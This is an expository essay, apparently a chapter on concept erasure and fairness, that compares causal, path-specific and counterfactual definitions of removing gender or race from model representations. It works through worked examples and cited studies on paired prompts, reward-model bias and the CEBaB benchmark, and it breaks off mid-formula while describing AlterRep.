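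Conditioning can also hide an effect. Under the direct-influence graph, intervening on gender changes people's occupations and therefore TC-LEACE's output, (a, 0.6a). Its conditional leakage is still zero because women and men are compared only within the same occupation. If a bank used that representation to set credit limits and gave nurses lower ones, women would receive lower limits because of the expectations that steered them into nursing. Conditional leakage is also zero under the common-cause graph, where gender has no influence on the limits.

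This matters less for the hospital, which wants to stop recipients from learning about tubes, regardless of how tubes and diagnoses came to be associated. If the bank permits occupation, it accepts every influence of gender that passes through occupation, so its justification for permitting occupation needs to take those influences into account.

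## The view that the causal path decides

A fourth definition treats each causal path from gender separately, instead of allowing everything that passes through a permitted variable. Information about gender counts as a remnant of gender only if gender produced it through a causal path that is an unacceptable basis for the decision. The idea comes from research on fair decisions.

Graduate admission at Berkeley in 1973 is a well-known example. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) reports that the university admitted 44% of male and 34% of female applicants, although acceptance rates within departments were about the same. More women had applied to the competitive departments. Gender therefore affected admission through the choice of department, and the dispute is about whether a university may let that path affect its decisions.

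### Resolving variables and proxy variables

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) defines a resolving variable as one that the protected attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A prediction exhibits unresolved discrimination if a directed path from the protected attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. For example, if department choice is resolving, the path from gender through department to admission is acceptable, but a direct path from gender to admission is not.

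A proxy variable is also an effect of the protected attribute, but we decide that it should not influence the prediction. Typical candidates are names, visual features and languages spoken at home. A prediction exhibits potential proxy discrimination if a directed path runs from the protected attribute to the prediction through a proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues focus on proxies partly because it is hard to say what intervening on somebody's race would involve, whereas anyone can change the name on an application.

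The discrimination is only "potential" because a proxy can affect a prediction along several paths whose effects cancel. They therefore also define its absence by intervention. A prediction R exhibits no proxy discrimination based on a proxy P if, for all values p and p′,

Pr(R | do(P=p)) = Pr(R | do(P=p′)).

The two approaches differ in how they treat variables that nobody has labelled as resolving or as proxies. Kilbertus and colleagues call the first the skeptic viewpoint, since every path from the protected attribute is suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable. Under the second, the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. If gender affects occupation and nobody has labelled occupation, a prediction based on occupation fails the first test and passes the second.

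### Removing a proxy's influence

Suppose an employer scores applicants using two features. P measures how feminine the applicant's first name sounds, and X is a rating from a reviewer who saw the name. Gender Z is +1 for women and −1 for men, and

P = Z + N₁

X = Z + 0.5P + N₂,

where N₁ and N₂ are independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Gender thus affects the rating through the name and also in other ways, such as through the jobs the applicant has held. The employer's score is R = λ₁P + λ₂X.

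Kilbertus and colleagues' procedure sets the proxy to a fixed value p, rewrites the score in terms of p and whatever else remains, and requires the result not to depend on p. Here this gives

R = (λ₁ + 0.5λ₂)p + λ₂(Z + N₂),

so λ₁ must equal −0.5λ₂. With λ₂ = 1, the score is X − 0.5P, which equals Z + N₂.

Hiding the name from the employer's model would not achieve this. The score would then be X, which still rises by 0.5 for each point of P because the reviewer saw the name. The model needs the name as an input to cancel the name's influence on the rating. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that leaving out the proxy is enough if it has no effect on the other features, but here the name affects the rating.

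The corrected score still averages 1 for women and −1 for men. The definition allows this difference because none of it passes through the name.

Regressing X on P and keeping the residual overcorrects for the name. The covariance of X and P is 2 and the variance of P is 2, so the slope is 1 and the residual is X − P, or Z − 0.5P + N₂. This score *penalises* feminine names by half a point per unit of P. The slope is too steep because gender affects both the name and the rating, and the regression attributes all of their association to the name. Kilbertus and colleagues warn against using such a residual as a "fair representation". LEACE would overcorrect in the same way, since erasing P from the vector (P, X) leaves (0, X − P).

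Removing unresolved discrimination is harder. If a resolving variable E, such as a qualification, replaces the name and the equations stay the same, the aim is to preserve gender's influence through E and cancel the rest. The score X − Z does this, since it equals 0.5E + N₂, but computing it requires the applicant's gender. A linear score that cannot use gender would have to ignore X altogether, and so would also lose the acceptable influence of E on X. An editor who erases the gender coordinate first can therefore no longer use it to correct the others.

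### From predictions to representations

Kilbertus and colleagues apply their definitions to predictions and do not discuss a network's hidden layers. To extend the definitions to H′, we add each coordinate of H′ to the causal graph as an effect of whatever attributes it encodes. This is reasonable because, when H′ is a predictor's only input, gender can affect the prediction only through those coordinates. If every path from gender to H′ is acceptable, so is every path from gender to a prediction computed from H′. Similarly, if H′ has the same distribution whatever value we give the proxy, so does the prediction.

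In the two-coordinate example, b is an effect of gender and a is an effect of occupation. Deleting b leaves only a. The total effect of gender on a is the difference between the share of people with a = +1 when we set everyone's gender to female and the share when we set it to male. This effect is 0.6 if gender influences occupation, and 0 if the two only share a common cause.

| Causal graph | Total effect of gender on a | Verdict if occupation is resolving | Verdict if occupation is a proxy |
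|---|---|---|---|
| Direct influence, Z → W | 0.6 | Gender erased | Gender not erased |
| Common cause, Z ← U → W | 0 | Gender erased (no label needed) | Label unavailable |

Under the common-cause graph, occupation is not an effect of gender, so it cannot be a resolving or proxy variable in this sense. No causal path leads from gender to a, so there is nothing to remove, even though a is still evidence about gender.

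The definition therefore requires removing less than most work on fair representations, which usually aims to remove everything that identifies a person's group. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) presents a proof that a fair representation harms performance if it removes sensitive information that ordinary training would have encoded and the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Judging by causal path can avoid some of this harm, because it allows the representation to keep sensitive information that arrived along an acceptable path.

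### Total, direct and path-specific effects

A total effect can be larger or smaller than the corresponding association. Makhlouf and colleagues describe a system that fires teachers partly based on how weak their classes were at the start of the year. It fires 5.8% of teachers with weak classes and the same share of those with strong ones. But in rich neighbourhoods, where weak classes are rare, it fires 25% of the teachers who get one. The firing rate would be 13% if every teacher had a weak class and 4.4% if every teacher had a strong one. The two 5.8% rates don't show this effect because the neighbourhood affects both the class and the decision.

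The total effect combines all the causal paths. The direct effect is what remains when we change the attribute but keep every intermediate variable at the value it would have had without the change. A path-specific effect covers any chosen set of paths. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) defines the unfair effect of an attribute on an outcome Y, for a set ρ of unacceptable paths, as

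E[Y(1, 0; ρ) − Y(0)].

The first term is the outcome when the attribute is 1 along the paths in ρ and 0 along all others. The second is the outcome when the attribute is 0 along every path.

Makhlouf and colleagues use a hiring example in which gender affects the decision directly, through education, and through hobbies. They treat education as a fair reason for a difference and a mechanical hobby as a proxy for gender. Suppose the decision is based on a score that sums the effects of these paths, and that being a woman instead of a man changes the score by −0.5 directly, −2 through hobbies and +3 through education. The total effect is +0.5, slightly in favour of women, but the two unacceptable paths, direct and through hobbies, have a combined effect of −2.5. An employer who reported only the total effect would miss this discrimination.

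### What makes a feature a proxy

Kilbertus and colleagues use "proxy" in one of several senses. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, separates a feature's capacity to stand in for a sensitive attribute from a model's use of the feature. This capacity is usually a matter of correlation, and almost any interesting feature correlates somewhat with race. Use is causal, since a model uses a feature only if the feature affects its output. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, give the example of face photographs. An algorithm can probably predict skin colour from them, but this doesn't mean that every system trained on them uses skin colour to anyone's disadvantage.

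Some authors hold that proxy discrimination also requires intent. Someone must select one group in order to reach another, as lenders did when they refused to serve predominantly Black neighbourhoods. Tschantz suggests that most writers think intent makes the discrimination worse but do not require it.

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, focus on why a feature is useful. They define a practice as proxy discrimination if it disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the decision-maker at least partly because of that harm. This includes redlining, as well as models that nobody designed to discriminate. If a legally prohibited trait helps to predict the outcome but is not among the model's inputs, training will lead the model to rely on other features that carry the same information.

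Prince and Schwarcz's main example is a life insurer whose model sets higher premiums for members of a Facebook group that campaigns to improve African Americans' access to testing for BRCA gene variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. Members are relatively likely to have a family history of these cancers. If the model also included applicants' genetic risk, membership would probably stop predicting claims, so membership is a proxy for genetic risk. If the insurer added applicants' race instead, membership would still predict claims just as accurately. Prince and Schwarcz conclude that membership is probably not a proxy for race, even though Black applicants would pay more.

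Someone who defines proxies by correlation would disagree, because membership is strongly associated with race. Someone who uses Kilbertus and colleagues' definition might also disagree, because race plausibly influences who joins the group, which would allow the analyst to label membership a proxy.

The disagreement can also go the other way. Tschantz describes an employer who wants workers with low healthcare costs and asks applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health causes both willingness and low costs, but neither causes the other. Weerts and colleagues give a similar case in which education affects both vocabulary and religious belief. A hiring model that uses vocabulary to infer applicants' qualifications could disadvantage religious applicants.

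| Feature, and what it may be a proxy for | Correlated with it? | An effect of it? | Useful because of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook group, genetic risk | Yes | Plausibly | Yes |
| Facebook group, race | Yes | Plausibly | Probably not |
| Cart-gathering, healthcare costs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vocabulary, religion | Yes | No | No |

Prince and Schwarcz's definition is difficult to apply to a representation, because usefulness depends on what someone wants to predict. Weerts and colleagues mention that women make fewer car insurance claims, so an insurer's model that has no data on gender or driving style may use part-time work as a substitute. It could use occupation in the same way. The coordinate a would then be a proxy for gender in the insurer's model, but perhaps not in the model of a hospital that needs to know who is a trained nurse. Someone who erases a concept and publishes H′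 before anyone has chosen a task cannot know which case applies.

Tschantz finds no single definition correct. He argues that the term "proxy discrimination" is more justified the more of these relationships hold and the stronger they are. He also doubts that researchers can turn the concept into a test for prohibited features, because a broad test would rule out almost all classification and a narrow one should have a different name.

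### Effects that cancel

The name example and LEACE both cancel one path against another, but LEACE cancels gender's influence only on average. In the score X − 0.5P, changing an applicant's name leaves that applicant's score unchanged. LEACE's output is a − 0.6b. Under the direct-influence graph, changing everybody from male to female raises the average of a by 1.2 through occupation, and the term −0.6b lowers the output's average by 1.2, so the total effect on the average is zero.

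If occupation is a resolving variable, this correction is wrong because the path through occupation was acceptable. LEACE has offset that path by adding a direct path from gender, which is unacceptable because no resolving variable lies on it. Under the common-cause graph, there is no path through occupation to offset, so only the unacceptable effect of −1.2 remains.

Comparing whole distributions instead of averages doesn't solve the problem. Under the common-cause graph, changing a person's gender flips the product a × b, but the product is +1 for half the population and −1 for the other half whether we make everybody female or everybody male. Tschantz discusses the same structure, in which a random input hides a feature's influence. He suggests that testing probabilities fits group fairness better, while holding the random input fixed fits individual fairness better. The second test is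 the appropriate one for someone who wants H′ to carry no objectionable influence on any particular person.

### Disputed graphs and mixed paths

The table of verdicts assumes that we know the causal graph. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) ran three standard graph-learning algorithms on the same US census records, which include people's sex, race, education, occupation and whether they earn more than $50,000. One algorithm found a direct effect of sex on salary and several indirect effects, including through marital status and working hours. Another produced a much sparser graph in which sex affects salary but race has no path to it. The third, which allows for unrecorded common causes, found a fully directed path to salary only from marital status and left the roles of sex, race and age unresolved.

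*Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) compared four algorithms with a benchmark graph for data on heart failure. The best algorithm recovered only 10 of the benchmark's 27 links, even ignoring the direction of the arrows, and the direct and indirect effects of the protected attribute looked qualitatively different under a learned graph. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) reports that even slight differences in the graph can significantly change estimates of fairness, and suggests combining such algorithms with expert knowledge.

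These results are evidence against inferring a causal graph automatically from data. They are weaker evidence against graphs that experts have argued for, though experts can also overlook a common cause. To address this, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) proposes calculating how unfair a supposedly fair classifier could be if there were an unmeasured common cause of up to some assumed strength.

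Even a correct causal graph doesn't determine which paths are acceptable. Zanna and colleagues note that education can be a legitimate reason for a difference in one account and a sign of accumulated disadvantage in another. If the data record people's degrees but not their access to schools, the graph omits the unequal access that produced those degrees, and education looks like an individual achievement. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes path-specific fairness as letting institutions decide which paths are admissible. This is a concern when an institution is judging its own decisions, since a bank that wants to use occupation has a reason to call it a resolving variable.

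Labels on variables can also be too coarse. Suppose some women became nurses because they wanted to, and others because surgical programmes rejected them for being women. An employer might accept the first path and not the second, but both groups have a = +1. No edit to a can keep one influence and remove the other, unless another coordinate records how people came to their jobs. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that a full treatment would judge each path separately, but they consider this tedious in practice and expect labels on variables to cover most relevant cases.

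A more basic objection is that gender and race may not belong in such graphs. According to Weerts and colleagues, some critics argue that nobody can check causal claims about an attribute that can't be manipulated. Others argue that a single node misrepresents a social category by treating it as separable from the social relations it is part of. Intervening on names avoids the first problem, but only for the part of race or gender that a name conveys.

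### Whether other definitions avoid these judgements

Defenders of the causal view reply that every other definition rests on similar judgements, which are left unstated. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that if no variable is resolving, the absence of unresolved discrimination becomes a causal counterpart of demographic parity. Someone who demands full independence has therefore decided that no influence of gender is acceptable, and also ruled out associations that gender did not cause. In the conditional definition, the permitted variable serves as a resolving variable. Zanna and colleagues agree that statistical criteria involve normative choices about which distributions or errors to equalise. Weerts and colleagues report the related argument that causal analysis at least requires an auditor to name the exact cause of the unfavourable treatment.

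This reply is convincing about the labels. A hospital that permits the diagnosis and a bank that calls occupation a resolving variable are both deciding which inferences about a person they will tolerate, and neither can derive that decision from data.

The reply is less convincing about the graph. The coordinate a carries 0.28 bits about gender under either graph, so reporting that number makes no causal claim that could be false. An auditor who judges by paths can get the facts wrong. If they assume a common cause when gender actually influences occupation, they will approve a representation in which gender has a total effect of 0.6, even if they consider occupation an unacceptable basis for the decision.

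But anyone who wants to know whether a difference came along an acceptable path needs some causal assumptions. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion computed from the joint distribution alone can settle this in general, even when everyone agrees on which variables are resolving. Their proof constructs two situations with identical data:

- In the first, gender influences a test score, the score influences the outcome, and the best predictor is the score.
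- In the second, gender influences the outcome, the outcome influences another feature, and the best predictor adds gender to that feature. The test score happens to equal the same sum.

The predictions are numerically identical. If the test score is resolving, only the second predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination, because it uses gender directly.

Zanna and colleagues propose that an auditor record which graphs are defensible and whether each finding is stable across them, sensitive to assumptions, or unresolved. In the two-coordinate example, the objection to LEACE is stable because its output depends directly on gender under both graphs. The verdict on deleting b is sensitive to the choice of graph if the auditor would reject any influence of gender through occupation. If the auditor accepts that influence, deleting b passes under both graphs, and the auditor doesn't need to settle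 how gender and occupation became associated.

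## What observational data can show about a counterfactual claim

Causal definitions depend on facts such as what a man's representation would have been if he had been a woman. Even an auditor who is certain of the causal graph cannot observe these facts, because a dataset contains only one version of each person. Researchers have therefore looked for statistical conditions that follow from a causal definition and that they can check with observational data.

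### Counterfactual fairness and counterfactual invariance

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction counterfactually fair if a person would have received the same prediction with a different protected attribute. Let Z be the attribute, X the person's other observed features and Ŷ the prediction. For every x, y, z and z′, they require

P(Ŷ under Z=z is y | X=x, Z=z) = P(Ŷ under Z=z′ is y | X=x, Z=z).

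Both sides describe the same real person, with features x and attribute z. Only the hypothetical value of the attribute differs.

Computing the right-hand side takes three steps. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, aggressive drivers and people of a certain race are both more likely to drive red cars, but only aggression causes accidents. An insurer first infers a driver's aggressiveness from the car's colour and the driver's race. It then changes the race in the causal model, and finally recomputes the colour and the premium with the aggressiveness unchanged. A premium that depends on colour alone would change, so it is unfair, while one that depends only on aggressiveness would stay the same. More generally, a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute doesn't affect.

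Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, apply the idea to any attribute that should not influence a prediction. Let X(z) be the input that would have occurred if Z had been z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′, except in cases of probability zero. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, show that for predictors that are functions of X, this definition is equivalent to Kusner and colleagues'. If f outputs the representation H′, erasure in the causal sense requires f to be counterfactually invariant to Z.

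### Which independence an invariant predictor must satisfy

Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant predictor produces a pattern in observational data that depends on the causal structure. In one of their examples, a model predicts whether readers will find a product review helpful, and the concept is the review's sentiment. Readers judge the text, so the text causes the label. In another, a model predicts a film's star rating from a review, and the concept is the film's genre. Reviewers write the text to explain their rating, so the label causes the text.

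| Direction | Source of the association between W and Z | An invariant predictor satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes text | Shared cause or selection | f(X) independent of Z, given W |
| Text causes label | Shared cause, no selection | f(X) independent of Z |
| Text causes label | Selection, no shared cause, and "purely spurious" | f(X) independent of Z, given W |

"Purely spurious" means that, given Z, the part of the text that Z doesn't affect contains all of the text's information about the label.

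The proof starts from the fact that an invariant predictor can use only this unaffected part of the text. In the helpfulness example, the unaffected part might be the review's topic. If a shared cause links sentiment to helpfulness, topic and sentiment are still independent. But both are associated with helpfulness, so comparing only helpful reviews can create an association between them, as with the mechanic's batteries and starters. In the film example, the rating influences the unaffected part and is associated with genre, so the unaffected part is also associated with genre. That association disappears among reviews with the same rating.

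Demographic parity requires predictions to be independent of Z. Equalized odds, another standard fairness condition, requires independence given the true label, so people with the same true label get the same distribution of predictions in every group. For an erased representation, demographic parity corresponds to full independence, and equalized odds corresponds to zero conditional leakage with the task label as the permitted variable. The causal structure thus determines which of these two conflicting statistical definitions an invariant representation has to meet.

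Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, match counterfactual fairness to demographic parity when the labels contain measurement error, to equalized odds when the data were selected by label, and to calibration when they were selected by the predictors. Calibration means that, among people with the same score, the outcome occurs at the same rate in every group. An auditor has to know which of these contexts applies before choosing a test.

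### Training with the matching penalty

Veitch and colleagues use these signatures as training penalties. With D as a measure of the distance between two distributions (they use maximum mean discrepancy), and with Z and W coded as 0 or 1, the penalties are

marginal = D(P(f | Z=0), P(f | Z=1))

conditional = D(P(f | Z=0, W=0), P(f | Z=1, W=0)) + D(P(f | Z=0, W=1), P(f | Z=1, W=1)).

They added either the marginal or the conditional penalty to the ordinary training loss of BERT classifiers. In the first experiment, they invented a concept by attaching one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the" in clothing reviews, and sampled the reviews so that the suffix agreed with the rating only 30% of the time. Since they controlled the suffix, they could swap it and see whether the prediction changed. The label causes the text here, so the conditional penalty is the appropriate one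 under the theorem. With that penalty, swapping the suffix changed 1.4% of predicted labels. With the marginal penalty, it changed 2.8% at best, and making predictions comparably stable severely reduced accuracy.

The second experiment used real sentiment. One task was to predict helpfulness, and the other was to predict whether the product had a "Clothing" tag, a case where the label causes the text. Veitch and colleagues tested the classifiers by swapping positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa. The matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to the swap in both tasks. On the clothing task, the marginal penalty made them more sensitive than they were with no penalty.

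The example of the nurses and surgeons suggests why. If a predictor of occupation uses only a, its average prediction differs between women and men. Training can reduce that difference by discarding information about occupation or by using gender to offset the difference, as LEACE does. The second method makes predictions more sensitive to gender.

Matching the penalty to the causal structure also helped when the correlation changed. Veitch and colleagues trained on reviews in which sentiment agreed with the label 30% of the time and tested at other rates. At 80%, the helpfulness classifier without a penalty did worse than chance, while classifiers with the matching penalty were much more accurate. On MultiNLI, where negation words are associated with contradictions, the conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy in the worst-performing group, but the marginal penalty did not.

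The results are encouraging, but the swaps cover only changes the experimenters knew how to make. Replacing adjectives from a list does not change sarcasm or faint praise. The helpfulness labels were also partly artificial, since Veitch and colleagues created their association with sentiment by setting different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews.

### Two populations with the same data

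Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their signatures are necessary for invariance but not sufficient. One reason is that independence is a property of whole distributions and doesn't guarantee invariance for each individual. Kusner and colleagues make the same point about the average effect of an intervention, which can be zero even if a decision rule strongly favours half the population and strongly disfavours the other half.

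The product a × b, which is independent of gender (+1 for 80% of each group), shows how much this matters. Under the direct-influence graph, whether it is counterfactually invariant depends on how each person's occupation would have responded to a change of gender. Here are two possibilities:

| A person would be | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse if female, a surgeon if male | 80% | 60% |
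| A surgeon if female, a nurse if male | 20% | 0% |
| A nurse either way | 0% | 20% |
| A surgeon either way | 0% | 20% |

In both populations, 80% of women and 20% of men are nurses. An impossible experiment that assigned gender at random would give the same figures. In the first population, changing anyone's gender also changes their occupation, so a and b flip together, their product stays the same, and the edit is invariant. The same edit fails for 40% of people in the second population, because they would keep their occupation and the product would flip.

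Fawkes and Evans analyse this structure in general. If a two-valued output takes one value with probability p in both groups, and Z has no common cause with the output, the share of people whose output would stay the same if Z changed can be anything from |1 − 2p| to 1. For the product, p is 0.2, so the share lies between 60% and 100%. The lower bound is this high only because the product takes one value much more often than the other. For an evenly split output, the share could be anything from 0% to 100%. Fawkes and Evans prove that independence conditions alone, however many the predictor satisfies, imply no lower bound.

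They also prove that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, a function is invariant only if it uses no variable affected by Z. "Almost all" means that the exceptions would have probability zero if someone drew the model's probabilities at random from a continuous range. So if gender affects every variable, only a constant prediction is invariant.

The theorem is a better argument against inferring invariance from independence than against the existence of invariant representations. A concept probably affects most coordinates of a real representation, but erasure can still be possible because some combination of those coordinates may not depend on the concept. For example, the mixed coordinates u and v (proportional to a + b and a − b) both depend on gender, but under the common-cause graph their sum does not. Such cancellation has measure zero among random models, but trained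 networks are not random draws, and this is an ordinary way for them to store two attributes.

Some goals require only conditional independence. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) applies Veitch and colleagues' theorem to data pooled from several sources, where the proportion of positive labels from each source may later change. If predictions are independent of the source given the label, their overall distribution depends only on how the model performs for each label and how common each label is. This kind of robustness doesn't require knowing what would have happened to any individual record if it had come from a different source.

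### Uninformative words that still matter

Information and influence also differ in a very small grammar. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) considers sentences with three parts: a food, a verb phrase that may be negated, and an adjective. The verb phrase and the adjective determine the sentiment, and the food has no effect on it.

A parameter α controls the association between food and sentiment. Positive sentences about pizza and negative ones about sushi each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the other two combinations each have probability (1 − α)/4. With α = 0.6, the four probabilities are the same as for the nurses and surgeons, and "pizza" predicts positive sentiment with 80% accuracy, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" would not change any sentence's sentiment.

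Two other parameters set the fractions of positive and negative sentences that contain no negation. If both are one half, positive sentences are split equally between "is delicious" and "isn't disappointing", and negative ones between "is disappointing" and "isn't delicious". Neither "isn't" nor "delicious" alone then provides any information about a sentence's sentiment, although changing either word reverses it.

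When these settings are combined, deleting every word that is individually informative about sentiment would remove "pizza" and keep all the words that determine the sentiment. A test for full independence would detect that the remaining words, taken together, still carry information about sentiment. It would also detect the dependence between "pizza" and sentiment, but the word counts don't show that the two dependences differ in kind.

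Eisenstein argues that words will almost always be informative individually, because they are uninformative only if probabilities in the grammar balance exactly, and a larger grammar has more probabilities that must balance. He concludes that separating harmful correlations from harmless ones requires knowledge of the subject matter. Even with a causal model, neither criterion supports the common intuition that a classifier should rely on "delicious" but be wary of "isn't", because negation and adjectives both affect sentiment.

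### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the causal definition adds little. They offer theorems that any predictor satisfying demographic parity can be trivially modified to be counterfactually fair, and that counterfactually fair predictors satisfy demographic parity.

The modification treats the predictor's output as a background trait of the person that the protected attribute doesn't affect. A new predictor then outputs that trait. Applied to a × b, this means assuming that some people are conventional and others unconventional, regardless of gender. That assumption is true in the first population above but false in the second. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness when someone else has specified the causal model. Their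 theorem covers the case where they can choose the model themselves.

Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original definition, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that treating a variable constructed from the data as a cause doesn't make it one. He gives a counterexample with a continuous score. Suppose scores are normally distributed within each group, and the prediction is how many standard deviations a person's score is above their own group's average. Predictions then have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds.

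For someone one standard deviation above average, the prediction in the other group would average ρ, with a variance of 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the scores that people would get as members of each group. The prediction is counterfactually fair only if ρ = 1, which means that everyone would keep their relative position. No dataset or experiment can determine ρ, because nobody has both scores.

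Silva accepts that parity can lead to counterfactual fairness under strong assumptions. If the score is X = Z + ε, and each person would have the same ε in either group, then X − Z satisfies both parity and counterfactual fairness. But this assumption about ε is itself counterfactual, and letting a person's ε vary by group could leave all observable results unchanged.

The other theorem also fails outside a special case. It assumes that the background variables used for prediction are independent of the protected attribute. Under the common-cause graph, a classifier that uses only a is counterfactually fair, but it labels 80% of women and 20% of men as nurses. The classifier does satisfy equalized odds for occupation, as Veitch and colleagues' theorem requires when the label causes the features.

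Rosenblatt and Witter also compared methods for predicting first-year grades, using a survey of US law students. The table gives each method's error and, in the last column, whether its predictions passed a test for equal medians across groups defined by race and sex.

| Method | Error | Passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression with all features | 0.881 | No |
| Causal model, error terms as inputs | 0.908 | No |
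| Parity by rescaling within groups | 0.919 | Yes |
| Parity by matching ranks | 0.921 | Yes |
| Causal model, latent "knowledge" | 0.936 | Yes |

The simple parity methods are more accurate than the only causal method that passes, and they keep everyone's rank within their group. These are practical advantages, but they can't show which method treats individuals as they would have been treated in another group, because the data contain no such comparison. Silva attributes failures like the error-term method's to incorrect causal models rather than to the definition. He also objects that Rosenblatt and Witter's version of a third causal method only omits race and sex, whereas the original uses only features that race and sex don't affect.

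Silva's argument that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are not equivalent is more convincing than Rosenblatt and Witter's argument that they are. Rosenblatt and Witter's work still supports a one-way test. If their independence assumption holds, a prediction that fails demographic parity cannot be counterfactually fair, though passing does not show that it is.

Data can show more under stronger assumptions. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) considers the version of counterfactual fairness that permits gender to affect admission through the choice of department. Within an assumed class of models, testing it is equivalent to testing a set of inequalities from research on instrumental variables. Data can refute fairness by violating these inequalities but can't prove it by satisfying them. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that counterfactuals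 become identifiable given two additional environments that meet a further assumption. The proof applies to models in which each observed case has a single counterfactual value, so the uncertainty that ρ represents doesn't arise.

### What paired prompts add

An experimenter can easily produce the missing comparison for a language model's response to a prompt by writing both versions of the prompt. Demir, Shen and colleagues built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's stated race or gender for *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026). They labelled 1,737 pairs "invariant", such as a request for cooking instructions, and 379 "dependent", such as a request for notable female or male filmmakers. They considered either treatment acceptable for the remaining 466.

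The pairs revealed a problem in the reward model, which scores responses during reinforcement learning. When Demir and colleagues gave it identical responses under both versions of a prompt, it scored them higher under the white version in 69.0% of the race comparisons and under the male version in 73.8% of the gender comparisons. A constant difference in scores does not affect their training method, which compares only responses to the same prompt. But the reward model also scored responses slightly higher under the version they were written for, which does encourage the language model to tailor its answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning made responses more helpful overall and increased the differences between groups.

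Pairs also let training target those differences without a theorem about whether text causes labels. Demir and colleagues' most successful objective takes the responses to both versions, swaps gendered or racial words so that all the responses address the same person, and scores them under the same prompt. It then penalises any difference in average reward. This objective produced the best ratings for open-ended answers, but like the three alternatives they tried, it only slowed the growth of bias. None of the trained models was as invariant as the starting model.

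The open-ended answers were important evidence because ordinary training lowered every rating of them, even though it looked harmless on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotyping. Equal average reward is an imperfect target because two pieces of advice can differ in substance and score equally well.

Training on a mixture of invariant and dependent pairs, with the penalty applied only to the invariant ones, preserved the quality of answers that should depend on race or gender. But the gap between groups in yes-or-no decisions was as large as with ordinary training, and the model trained with the most successful objective gave fewer correct answers to questions that call for different treatment.

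In a pair of prompts, the edit defines the counterfactual. This avoids the problem of the two populations, but it also makes the question narrower than the one Kusner and colleagues asked. Two prompts about a nurse, one female and one male, differ in b but have the same a. They can show whether the model responds to the stated gender, but not whether gender also affects its output by having helped make this person a nurse.

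## Removing a concept or changing its value

Demir and colleagues use paired prompts that replace one gender with another, whereas erasure is meant to leave no gender. Critics doubt that a representation without gender is possible. Every nurse has some gender, and the subject of an English sentence is either singular or plural. If every input has the concept, there is no example of what an erased representation should look like, and swapping one value for another may be a better test of whether a model relies on the concept.

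### Absent, undisclosed or different

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, make this objection with the sentence "The boy with the keys locks the door". To supply the verb, a language model needs the grammatical number of the subject. Changing that number corresponds to replacing "boy" with "boys" in the text, but removing it corresponds to no edit, because English has no noun without a number.

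This is right about number itself, but a text may not specify the number. "The sheep" may be one animal or several, and a biography without names or pronouns may not reveal its subject's gender. We can therefore think of an erased representation as belonging to a text that does not reveal the concept's value. This is enough for a hospital that shares X-ray representations. Someone who wants to explain a model has a harder choice, because withholding a value and changing it are different experiments.

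Restaurant reviews make the difference easy to see, because a review can simply leave out the food. Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, started from 2,299 real reviews and paid crowdworkers to rewrite them so that the food, service, noise or ambiance became positive, negative or "unknown" (not mentioned). The resulting benchmark has 15,089 texts. The paper illustrates the design with an invented review:

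| Version of the review | Overall rating |
|---|---|
| "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" | 4 |
| Food changed to negative | 2 |
| Food left out | 3 |
| Service changed to positive | 5 |
| Service left out | 5 |

Leaving out the food costs one star, and making it bad costs two. For the service, either edit adds one star.

A removal test can also miss a dependence. Suppose a hiring model accepts anyone for whom a + 1.5b is above zero, where a is occupation and b is gender, as before. A female nurse scores 2.5. Deleting b lowers her score to 1, still above zero, so the test shows no effect on the decision. But the model rejects a male nurse, who scores −0.5, so the decision does depend on gender. The opposite error can occur when a model treats women and men identically but is less confident about any text that does not mention gender, because removing gender then changes its confidence.

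### Building a counterfactual representation

An experimenter who cannot rewrite the text can try to estimate the counterfactual representation, which is the vector the input would have had with another value of the concept. AlterRep does this with the classifiers from INLP. Where INLP deletes each vector's component along every classifier's direction w, AlterRep also adds each component back with the sign that the target value requires:

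h_new = P h + α × Σ (±|w · h|) w.

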